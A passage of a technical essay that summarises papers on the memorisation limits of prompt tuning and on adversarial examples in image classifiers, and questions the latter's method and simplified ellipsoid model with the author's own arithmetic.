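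The linear growth can't continue forever. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of input-output pairs a transformer can memorize through its prompt grows at most linearly with the prompt's length. It also proves that this number has a ceiling however long the prompt is, which depends on the model's parameters and the maximum size of the vectors.

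Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a related explanation for images in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They collected inputs that a network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence, and estimated the number of dimensions in which these inputs vary. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. They argue that a set filling nearly every dimension must come close to every image. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust, as expected from this argument.

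Part of that correlation may come from the method. Salvatore and colleagues started each search from random noise and stopped once the network was confident enough. If a network is easy to fool, the noise hardly has to change, so the collected inputs keep nearly all the dimensions of the noise (author's observation).

Their simplified model, which replaces the set with a random ellipsoid in 3,072 dimensions, is also less conclusive than it appears. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises to the maximum, its squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. The remaining distance is about 7, four times the L2 length of an 8-level change to every value (author's arithmetic), so an ordinary attack in this model would still not reach the set.
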